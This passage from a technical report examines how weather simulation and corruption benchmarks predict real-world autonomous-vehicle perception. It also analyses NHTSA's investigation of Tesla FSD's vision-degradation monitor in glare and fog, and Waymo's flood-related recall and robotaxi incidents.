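Simulated snow seems to recover more than half of the 41-point difference between clear and real-snow training, but snow probably caused only a small part of that difference. In the 2022 experiment by Hahner and colleagues, the same detector lost less than 6 points in heavy snow when the test car and its lidar stayed the same. Here, the clear-trained detector was also tested with a different lidar and on Canadian roads. Training on real snow scans prepared the detector for all of these changes. The simulation may have done some of this too, because it includes a network trained to reproduce the brightness of points in the target data. Training on clear scans from CADC's car would have separated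 the effect of the snow from the effect of the car.

Results for cameras are less encouraging. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added simulated fog to 270,000 clear images from Waymo's public dataset. Detectors trained with the simulated fog beat those trained on clear images when tested on simulated fog. On 1,140 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog, they did slightly worse, with mean APs of 6.3 and 5.9 against 6.5 for the clear-trained detector. A developer who tested only on simulated fog would therefore have chosen a detector that did worse on real fog.

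All these scores are very low, presumably because the camera and roads were also unfamiliar. Training on real foggy images from the same dataset as the test images raised the score to 25.5. Training on simulated fog first and then real fog lowered it to about 25 at the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, but raised it to between 25.7 and 26.7 at ten times that rate. Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the test images, so even this small gain may be overstated. A modest number of real images was far more useful than 270,000 simulated ones, though partly because the real images came from the same camera as the test set.

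### Corruption benchmarks for 3D detection

Corruption benchmarks add damage of known strength to an existing test set. Michaelis and colleagues' benchmark does this for photographs, and *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does it for lidar. *Robo3D* tested 34 models on eight kinds of simulated damage, each at three strengths. It used Hahner and colleagues' methods to simulate fog, snow and wet ground. The other five kinds include motion blur, missing laser beams and interference from other lidars.

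*Robo3D*'s main score, the corruption error, compares a model's errors with those of a fixed baseline, and lower is better. Suppose a detector scores 60, 50 and 40 at the three strengths of fog, and the baseline scores 50, 40 and 30. Each error is 100 minus the score, so the detector's errors total 150 and the baseline's total 180. The corruption error is 150/180, or 83%. A second score, the resilience rate, divides the detector's average score under corruption by its score on clean data. If this detector scores 70 on clean data, its resilience rate is 50/70, or 71%.

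The two scores can rank detectors in opposite orders. A detector that scores 80 on clean data and also averages 50 in fog has the same corruption error but a resilience rate of only 63%. Kong and colleagues found that detectors with higher clean scores often kept a smaller share of those scores under corruption. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* that performance under corruption was highly correlated with clean accuracy. Both findings can hold because a detector with a higher clean score can lose a larger share of it and still score higher under corruption.

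Dong and colleagues tested lidar, cameras and combinations of the two under 27 corruptions at five strengths. The weather corruptions are snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. For lidar, fog strength is defined by a physical quantity, visibility (MOR), which ranges from about 600 metres down to 50. For cameras, it is defined by a preset in an image-editing library plus a layer of grey. A detector that combines the sensors may therefore receive a lidar scan and a camera image with different fog densities. Mohamed and Huang's software avoids this by calculating both from a single visibility value.

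These benchmarks are still in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) tests robustness on Dong and colleagues' corrupted versions of KITTI and nuScenes. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) relies mainly on their corrupted KITTI scenes but also tests on 442 samples of real fog.

### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

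Five detectors were tested both in *Robo3D*'s simulated fog and in real dense fog in Hahner and colleagues' 2021 experiment. Part-A² had the lowest error in simulated fog but came fourth in real fog, while PV-RCNN rose from third to first. Clear-weather scores predicted the real-fog ranking better, with only the bottom two detectors swapped. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *Robo3D* because its detectors were trained on different data, and five detectors is a small sample.

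Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison for ten detectors, using the rainy scenes in nuScenes, and concluded that their simulated weather was consistent with real weather. The rankings in simulated and real rain were close, but simulated rain wrongly placed PointPillars, a lidar detector, above two camera detectors. The ranking in sunny scenes matched the one in real rain exactly. Simulated rain also gave the wrong size of effect for cameras. BEVFormer, one of the two camera detectors, scored 41.0 in sunny scenes, 44.0 in real rain and 25.0 in simulated rain.

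Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test for cameras in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They compared how segmentation models trained on Cityscapes scored on 15 artificial corruptions with how the same models scored on ACDC's real weather. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean the artificial scores predicted the real ones perfectly along a straight line, and 0 would mean they didn't predict them at all.

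| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones overall, though not for every condition. A straight-line prediction accounts for 75% of the variation between models for snow but only 12% for fog (the squared correlations). One likely reason is that this benchmark's fog, unlike the fog in Foggy Cityscapes, does not vary with distance.

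The oddest result is for frost, which the benchmark simulates by laying a semi-transparent picture of frost over the photograph. Models' scores on these images predicted their scores in real fog much better than their scores in artificial fog did. This suggests that the correlations partly measure how good a model is in general, rather than how well the corruption imitates the weather. As with the rainy scenes in nuScenes, a fair test would check whether the models' clear-weather scores predict the real scores just as well, in which case the simulation adds nothing to the ranking.

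A smaller test gives some support to simulation. Li and colleagues trained their own method and L4DR on simulated weather, then ran both unchanged on real weather data from K-Radar. Their method, which they designed for unfamiliar weather, kept a lead of 2.7 to 3.6 points over L4DR.

### Weather from world models

Physical simulators use equations for each effect, while generative models learn from recordings what weather looks like. A world model is a generative model that produces what a car's sensors would record as the car moves through a scene. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images. One published example simulates a drive across the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow.

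Auganix's *Waymo Launches Generative 3D World Model to Train Self-Driving Cars* reports that users of the model can change the weather with a text prompt and turn ordinary dashcam video into a multi-sensor simulation. The model can also generate situations Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a flooded residential area or snow on a road lined with palm trees, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. NVIDIA's Cosmos models can also redraw a driving video in different weather. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* presents a newer world model that lets users change the weather while the simulation runs.

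These examples show that the models can generate weather on request, but not that a real lidar would record the same thing. Ordinary video shows how a snowstorm looks but not how much laser light each flake returns, so the generated lidar data has to be based on whatever snow is in Waymo's own recordings. There is no real scan of a snowy tropical road to compare the output with.

To validate such a model, researchers could use it to add snow to a clear drive from the Boreas dataset, then count the false points at each distance and the road points that disappear. They could compare those counts, and a detector's errors, with those from a real snowy drive along the same route.

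Fog that looks more realistic does not necessarily make better training data. Mohamed and Huang showed pairs of simulated foggy images to 22 people, who judged the new method's fog more realistic than an older method's 93% of the time. But when both methods used the same distance estimates, training a detector first on the new fog gave no measurable advantage. The detector's average score was slightly higher with the older fog, 27.9 compared with 27.2.

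### What the simulator leaves out

The main objection to simulated weather is that a physical simulator contains only the effects its makers thought of. Hahner and colleagues simulate falling snow and wet roads, but not snow that settles on parked cars, piles up at the kerb or freezes to the lidar's window. A detector can do well on their simulated data and still fail when slush covers the lens. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they never combine corruptions, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could list all the corruptions that occur in the real world.

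Another limit is that these datasets keep their original labels. The correct boxes are the same before and after snow is added, so the simulation can represent covariate shift but not concept shift. Even with realistic flakes, it won't include drivers forming two lanes on a three-lane road, as they may in real snow.

Generative models could learn effects that nobody programmed, if those effects appear in the training data. But some of that data is itself simulated. *OmniLiDAR* (2026), which presents a model for generating lidar scans, uses physical simulation to build its weather data. The model's generated snow is therefore likely to lack any effects that the simulator leaves out.

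Defenders of simulation can reply that it is still an inexpensive way to expose known weaknesses. It also lets engineers change the fog while keeping the street the same, which road recordings don't allow. They can increase the fog until the detector loses a particular pedestrian, and repeat the test on every new version of the software.

A failure in such a test still needs checking against real data. BEVFormer's collapse in simulated rain would have led engineers to work on a problem that hardly existed in the real rainy scenes. A pass is also limited evidence, because the test covers only the effects that the simulator includes.

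Training doesn't have to imitate particular weather. Because real damage is hard to predict, Kong and colleagues trained a network for labeling lidar points to give similar answers whether or not a random share of the points was missing. Together with a change in how the network groups points, this cut its average corruption error from 100% to 96%. Mixing pieces of different scenes during training cut it to 86% on its own, and using all three methods cut it to 83%. These tests also used simulated damage, so the result still needs to be confirmed in real snow.

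## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's name for a Level 2 system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. It relies on cameras alone. Since October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in which Teslas using FSD drove into glare, fog or dust. The experiments described so far mostly scored perception on recorded or simulated scenes. On the road, the driver may also be able to prevent a crash if the car warns them in time.

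### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. On 17 October 2024, after four such reports from Tesla, it opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) covering about 2.4 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the cars in these crashes had entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury.

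NHTSA first described the problem as a failure of FSD's engineering controls to respond properly to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to a failure of Tesla's degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect impaired camera vision and warn the driver. Tesla developed the monitor in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely only on cameras, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Every camera loses contrast in fog, and the narrower description concerns whether the car detects that loss and warns the driver early enough.

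On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, now including the 2025 and 2026 model years. This figure counts cars with FSD, whether or not they have failed.

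The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. The timing suggests the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA does not say so. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

### What NHTSA found

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, lists nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

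Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, though NHTSA doesn't say how many. NHTSA found that in each one, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* applies this finding to all the crashes, but NHTSA's wording most naturally refers only to the additional ones.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that its updated monitor may have affected three of them if the cars had been running it. The update might still not have prevented those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to act on it. Tesla's analysis gives no reason to expect a different outcome in the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated version.

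The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying and analysing such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. No owner complaints were on file when the analysis opened, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, because a driver may never notice a missing warning unless the car then does something wrong.

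### When the monitor uses the same cameras

A monitor's task is easier than the driving model's because it only has to recognise that fog could be hiding a car, not find the car. Mud across the lens or a dense fog bank changes most of the image, so a monitor that uses the same cameras may well detect it.

The harder cases are damaged images that resemble good ones. In moderate fog, the nearby road still looks fairly normal and nothing is visible in the distance, as on an empty road. Pale dust over a pale road could have the same effect, as could a low sun that washes out only the part of the image showing the car ahead.

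If FSD has tracked a car 60 metres ahead for several seconds and the car vanishes without turning off the road, the monitor can infer that something is probably wrong with the view. If FSD never detected the car, the monitor can judge the view only from the image's appearance.

A monitor's overall detection rate can therefore be misleading. The rate should be measured in the scenes where the driving model fails. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes with glare and a car ahead, the driving model misses the car in 100, and the monitor fails to report the glare in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, they occur together in about 10 scenes, but if the same images cause both, they occur together in all 100. The monitor detects the glare in 90% of the scenes either way, but in the second case it never gives a warning when the driving model misses the car.

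Training can also make the monitor and the driving model fail together. If the monitor is a neural network that learned from few examples of dust, dust is a distribution shift for the monitor as well as for the driving model. Using separate networks would not solve this if both learned from the same recordings.

Other sources of information could make the monitor less dependent on the forward cameras. Radar could detect a vehicle the cameras have missed. A stored map could show that a road sign should be visible 80 metres ahead. The time and GPS data are enough to calculate whether the car is heading into a low sun. Side cameras might help with glare, which mostly affects the cameras facing the sun, but much less with fog, which surrounds the car.

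Making the monitor more sensitive also produces more false alerts. Suppose one minute of driving in 1,000 involves seriously impaired vision, and the monitor raises an alert in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than one in ten is correct, and drivers may learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alerts to 100 but also reduce the correct ones to 60, leaving 40 of the 100 impaired minutes without a warning.

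### How much a late warning is worth

At 70 miles per hour a car travels 31.3 metres each second. If a driver who has been relying on FSD needs three seconds after an alert to look up, understand the situation and press the brake, the car travels 94 metres before the driver brakes. The three seconds are assumed, and the real time varies a great deal between people and situations. A driver who is already watching closely might need 1.5 seconds, or 47 metres, while one looking at a phone might need five, or 156 metres.

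Braking comes on top of that. At 7 m/s², the figure used earlier for dry asphalt, the car needs another 70 metres to stop, so a driver with a three-second takeover needs the alert 164 metres before a stationary vehicle. If the car does not brake by itself and nobody steers around the obstacle, the speed at impact depends on the timing of the alert:

| Alert before impact at constant speed | Speed at impact |
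|---|---|
| 3 seconds or less | 70 mph |
| 4 seconds | 52 mph |
| 5 seconds | 23 mph |
| 5.3 seconds | no impact |

An alert immediately before the crash therefore barely helps, and nearly all the benefit comes from the last second or two of extra notice. The driver needs less distance if the vehicle ahead is moving. If it is travelling at 40 miles per hour, a gap of about 53 metres is enough for the driver to slow to its speed in time.

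Fog makes early warning harder. With a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 100 metres, less than 1% of an object's contrast survives at 164 metres, so the monitor has to react to the fog itself rather than wait for signs of trouble with a particular object. The car could also slow down. If it can detect obstacles only within 100 metres and depends on a driver who needs three seconds to take over, it can stop in time from speeds up to about 49 miles per hour. Slowing to that speed when the fog begins would protect the driver whether they respond to the alert or miss it.

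### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the timing just described. For each visibility condition that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also asks whether the car slows, brakes or steers before handing over and, for each crash, how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact. The answers would show whether an alert was late because the monitor reacted slowly or because it did not recognise the condition until the end.

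NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. This is difficult for Tesla to answer from its own logs, because a condition the monitor misses produces no alert. NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with measured fog density where Tesla has it. Those distances could be compared directly with the stopping distances above.

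In other questions, NHTSA treats the monitor as a trained classifier. For two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it asks for the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, and the counts of correct alerts, false alerts and misses. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alerts and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes caused more misses.

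In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and wants to see any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Frequent false alerts might be one reason to make an alert less intrusive. But a silent yellow message is easier to miss, especially for someone who isn't looking at the screen, so the change could lengthen the takeover time even if the monitor became faster.

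NHTSA's best-known request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already submitted the document during the preliminary evaluation, though Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA is demanding it. NHTSA now wants the material behind it, including emails, meeting notes, test records and the original data, and an explanation of how the document relates to changes in the monitor's design. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

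The title suggests that someone at Tesla had found cases where radar helped, but the contents are not public. They could describe a few unusual drives or a systematic comparison. The test records would be much more informative than the title, particularly if Tesla ran the same scenes with and without radar and counted both missed vehicles and false braking.

### Tesla's position

Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times, as NHTSA acknowledges. So does the definition of Level 2, whether or not the car issues an alert. On this view, a driver who can see fog ahead doesn't need an alert about it, and a late alert doesn't excuse failing to brake.

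The argument is strongest for dense fog, which the driver can see as well as the camera can, and weaker for glare. A driver with sunglasses and a sun visor may see the car ahead clearly and assume that FSD has detected it too. The first sign that it hasn't may be that the Tesla doesn't slow down, and by then much of the braking distance is gone. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

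In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. One is a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed that post would have less reason to take over in a snowstorm, whatever the manual requires.

The case against radar is that its readings can conflict with the cameras', and removing it may well have reduced false braking. According to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, Musk conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar plus cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, reports that the company's engineers had advised against removing it.

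This argument applies mainly to letting radar control the car. Radar could instead just check the cameras, triggering an alert when it detects a vehicle that they don't. Car radar is best at detecting moving vehicles. The check would still produce some false alerts, and cars built without radar couldn't get it through a software update.

Tesla also points to better use of the cameras. In an April 2025 earnings call cited by NHTSA, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability and said that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could help, because ordinary processing may turn a bright area pure white even though the sensor recorded differences within it. But where pixels have reached their physical maximum, the raw readings don't differ either. Saying that the capability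 eliminates the degradation is therefore a strong claim, which would need tests with the sun at different heights and at different distances from the vehicle ahead in the image.

Raw readings would probably help less in fog. Suppose a pixel can record at most 10,000 photons, and the dark coat and wall from the earlier example are now both 100 metres away in fog with an MOR of 100 metres. The pixel would record about 7,625 photons from the coat and 7,725 from the wall. That is a difference of 100 photons, while the random noise in each reading is about 88. An 8-bit image with evenly spaced steps would have steps of about 39 photons, which is already finer than the noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels would reduce the noise, but that works with the processed image too.

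Newer software may be considerably better than the versions involved in the nine crashes. Tesla's release notes from December 2024 list improved camera cleaning and handling of blocked views. NHTSA has asked Tesla how much each relevant change was expected to reduce crashes, how much it actually did, and which of the crashed cars had photon counting or the newer monitor. Any of the six later incidents that involved updated cars would be useful evidence of the problems that remain.

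### What would give a failure rate

The nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA selected only cases where visibility was poor and a crash happened. When the monitor alerts the driver in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report. A monitor that worked in 990 of 1,000 dangerous situations could still have failed in all nine crashes, if they all came from the other ten situations.

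The crashes also don't show whether FSD is more dangerous than a human in the same conditions, since people crash in fog and glare too. The comparison depends on how far FSD drove in poor visibility, because nine crashes in 9 million miles would be ten times the rate of nine in 90 million. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, split between FSD, other driver assistance and manual driving. That provides part of the mileage data needed to calculate a rate, but NHTSA did not ask for a split by visibility.

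A useful comparison would need the miles driven with FSD and by hand in measured fog, dust and low sun, on similar roads and in similar cars, with every crash counted by the same rule. Tesla could estimate the conditions by combining each car's position and time with weather records and the angle of the sun. Using the monitor's own alerts to identify poor visibility would leave out the miles in which the monitor failed to detect it. The crash count should include crashes shortly after a handover, and NHTSA's definition includes them if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash.

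Missing crashes would also bias the result. In a letter about Tesla's data, Senator Markey's office objects that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the report, so Tesla's automatic count may omit some of the worst crashes. Investigators would need to check the count against police and insurance records.

Testing the monitor itself would require a random sample of drives in poor visibility, including those that ended safely. For each drive, an independent sensor could establish how far the cameras should have been able to see, and the logs would show whether and when the monitor gave an alert. Near misses matter because the monitor has still failed if it gave no alert and the driver braked just in time.

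### The investigation in December 2026

The engineering analysis still appears to be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about reducing false alerts to 23 September. Electrek says an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027.

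Much of the evidence may never become public. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire answer, leaving no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks the same protection for marked information about eight reported incidents. Redactions also limit what outsiders can learn from federal crash records, according to Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026). Outside researchers therefore can't check Tesla's estimate that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes.

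Tesla has begun to operate cars in which nobody can respond to a warning. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the company put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's inquiry concerns the car's certification under vehicle safety standards, not its performance in fog. But if glare or dust impairs the cameras, the system has to detect the problem and stop the car safely by itself.

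## Waymo's robotaxis and flooded roads

Tesla's system relies on a driver to catch its mistakes, but a Waymo robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so its software must both recognise a hazard and choose the right response. On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car detected flood water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The current carried the car into Salado Creek. According to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026), the car was recovered days later.

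### Recall 26E026

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the accident. The defect is that, on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covers all 3,791 Waymo vehicles equipped for driverless operation. Waymo estimates that all of them have the defect because it lies in their shared driving system.

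Waymo applied an interim remedy on the day of the accident and decided on a recall four days later. The remedy narrows the cars' operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places where higher-speed roads are more likely to flood. As described in the filing, it does not change what a car does once it reaches the water.

NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the final remedy as under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report when the remedy is ready. As of early December 2026, no amended report appears to be public. A later Waymo recall, over freeway construction zones, progressed faster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* lists software changes that improve recognition of these zones and slow the car near them, and Waymo began returning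 to freeways on 25 June.

About two weeks before the April accident, flood water stranded another empty Waymo car in San Antonio, according to *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026). Waymo cars with passengers aboard had also got stuck in floods in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Nobody was hurt. The recall's chronology begins on 20 April and includes none of these cases.

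### Detection followed by the wrong response

The San Antonio car detected the water and slowed down because of it, so it would have passed a perception test that measured only whether it detected the flood. In the fog and glare crashes, the Teslas may never have detected the vehicle ahead.

The cause field in the filing is blank, so it isn't clear why the car kept going. It may have underestimated the water's depth, or it may have had no good estimate and followed a rule that only required it to slow down. The phrase "potentially untraversable" suggests that the software had at least detected that the road might be impassable.

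Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time to assess the hazard and makes any collision less severe. It also works for a puddle. In deep water, the danger comes mainly from the depth and the current, so a car can float away whether it enters at 15 mph or 30 mph. Slowing down then helps only if the car stops before it reaches the water. Stopping from 40 mph takes about 36 metres, based on the earlier braking figure for a slick wet street.

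The filing doesn't explain why the defect concerns higher-speed roads. The software may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind when stopping in a fast lane.

The case also resembles concept shift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose that one in 500 sheets of water across a lane is impassable in ordinary rain, and one in five is in a flash flood. The water can look identical from the car in both conditions, but slowing is usually right in ordinary rain and stopping is right in a flash flood. The software could tell the two situations apart if it took flood warnings as an input. It is unknown whether a mistake of this kind caused the accident.

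### Judging depth from the surface

A few more centimetres of water can be enough to sweep a car off the road. Suppose a car weighs 2.2 tonnes, its flat underside measures 8 square metres and sits 15 centimetres above the road, and no water gets in. Each centimetre of water above the underside then reduces the load on the tyres by 80 kilograms. The table compares two depths, with a current of 2 metres per second hitting the car from the side.

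| Water depth | Weight left on the tyres | Sideways push | Grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1,000 kg | about 1,500 N | about 4,900 N |
| 38 cm | 360 kg | about 2,300 N | about 1,800 N |

In flowing water, the car stays in place at a depth of 30 centimetres but slides at 38. This calculation assumes a friction coefficient of 0.5, a drag coefficient of 1.1 and a side 4.5 metres long, and ignores the wheels. At about 43 centimetres, the car would float even in still water. Underestimating the depth by 8 centimetres can therefore be enough for the car to slide, and it has to make its estimate from 36 metres away.

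Lidar can't measure that depth directly. From a height of 2 metres, its beam meets water 36 metres ahead at an angle of only 3°, and a smooth surface reflects about 70% of the light away from the car. Clear water 30 centimetres deep absorbs more than 99% of the remaining light on its way to the road and back, if the beam's wavelength is 905 nanometres. The echo from the submerged road is therefore less than a thousandth as strong as the echo from a dry one, and mud weakens it further. At 1550 nanometres, a few millimetres of water absorb nearly all the light.

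The lidar may therefore record no points where the water is, or false ones if the deflected beam hits something farther on. A thin film of water can also make road points vanish, as in the wet-road simulation by Hahner and colleagues, so missing points can't be used to tell whether the water is a millimetre or half a metre deep. Ripples and floating mud may return some light, which helps to locate the surface but not the bottom.

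A camera also has difficulty measuring the water's depth, because it records brown water or a reflection of the sky, and either may look the same whether the water is shallow or deep. Radar does no better, because at the absorption rate given earlier for water on a radar's cover, one millimetre of water absorbs over 99% of the power in a single pass.

Software can estimate depth indirectly from a stored map that includes the road's height. Still water is level, so its depth at any point is the height of the water's edge minus the height of the road there. If the edge lies where the road is 60 centimetres above the bottom of a dip, the water at the bottom is 60 centimetres deep. But on a 2% slope, misplacing the edge by 5 metres changes the estimate by 10 centimetres, more than the margin in the example. The estimate can also be wrong if fast-flowing water isn't level or if a flood has washed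 away part of the road since it was mapped.

Other objects help show how deep the water is. If a kerb 15 centimetres high has disappeared, the water beside it is at least that deep. A car of similar height that crosses without trouble is better evidence, at least for its own lane and that moment.

### Atlanta, one month after the interim remedy

On 20 May more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). An empty Waymo car got stuck in the flood. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert and before Waymo's own operational triggers could take effect.

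Accounts differ on whether the car's own software stopped it. According to Waymo, as reported by Quartz (2026), the car encountered a flooded road and stopped. But Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo car standing in water almost up to its headlights. If that was the same car, any command to stop came too late to keep it out of the flood.

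Another car had a passenger, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. Her ride, described in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), took two and a half hours instead of 20 minutes. The car got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out on its own. It took the right-hand lane under a bridge, although the left had less water and other cars were getting through more easily. It got stuck a third time, and an agent reversed it again.

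The second incident looks like a worse failure than the one in San Antonio because, by Knudsen's account, the car didn't slow down. The first shows how hard it can be to reach a minimal risk condition, since the place the car chose for a safe stop was under water. A church car park is not a higher-speed road, so the problem seems wider than the defect described in the recall filing. Waymo told the newspaper that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that the storm had delayed "a handful" of others.

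By 21 May Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service had not yet resumed, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

### San Francisco on 18 November

Waymo had tracked the November storm in advance and reduced its San Francisco fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after people began posting videos of stopped cars.

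The best-documented car seems to have stopped as a precaution. At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manholes at Oak and Cole Streets and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car stopped in front of the spouting water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable. Nothing in the article suggests that the car was damaged, but it includes no explanation from Waymo. Avoiding the water directly ahead may also have been right, since a flood can lift a manhole cover and hide the hole.

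A car carrying a passenger named Edward Frazer was also still working. It pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half as it reached flooded streets, but it drove on between stops, which it could not have done if water had disabled it.

The Machine Record lists one car as disabled, at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, but gives no cause. Several more Waymo cars were apparently stalled on Oak Street, but "stalled" in the news reports could mean that they had stopped as a precaution, broken down or become stuck behind other traffic. The available evidence therefore points to two cautious stops, one disabled car and an unknown number of others.

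The two cautious cars did roughly the opposite of the one in San Antonio. Waymo may have changed the software since April, but the streets were also different, and the defect behind the recall concerned higher-speed roads. Without the cars' logs, it is too early to treat their behaviour as evidence that a fix worked.

### When stopping is worth the cost

A car that may be facing deep water can go on or stop, and the water may or may not be passable. That gives four outcomes:

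| | Car proceeds | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Water is impassable | The car loses control or gets stuck, as in San Antonio | The car avoids the flood but may block the road |
| Water is passable | The trip continues | The car delays its passenger and may block a usable lane, as on Oak Street |

Let p be the probability that the water is impassable, F the harm from driving into impassable water and B the harm from an unnecessary stop. If stopping in front of impassable water costs nothing, the car should stop when

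p × F > (1 − p) × B

or, rearranged, when p is greater than B / (B + F). Suppose driving into a flood is 200 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. The car should then stop whenever p is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If p is 1% each time, 99 of every 100 stops will be unnecessary, yet stopping is still the better choice. Needless stops are therefore not proof of a bad decision rule.

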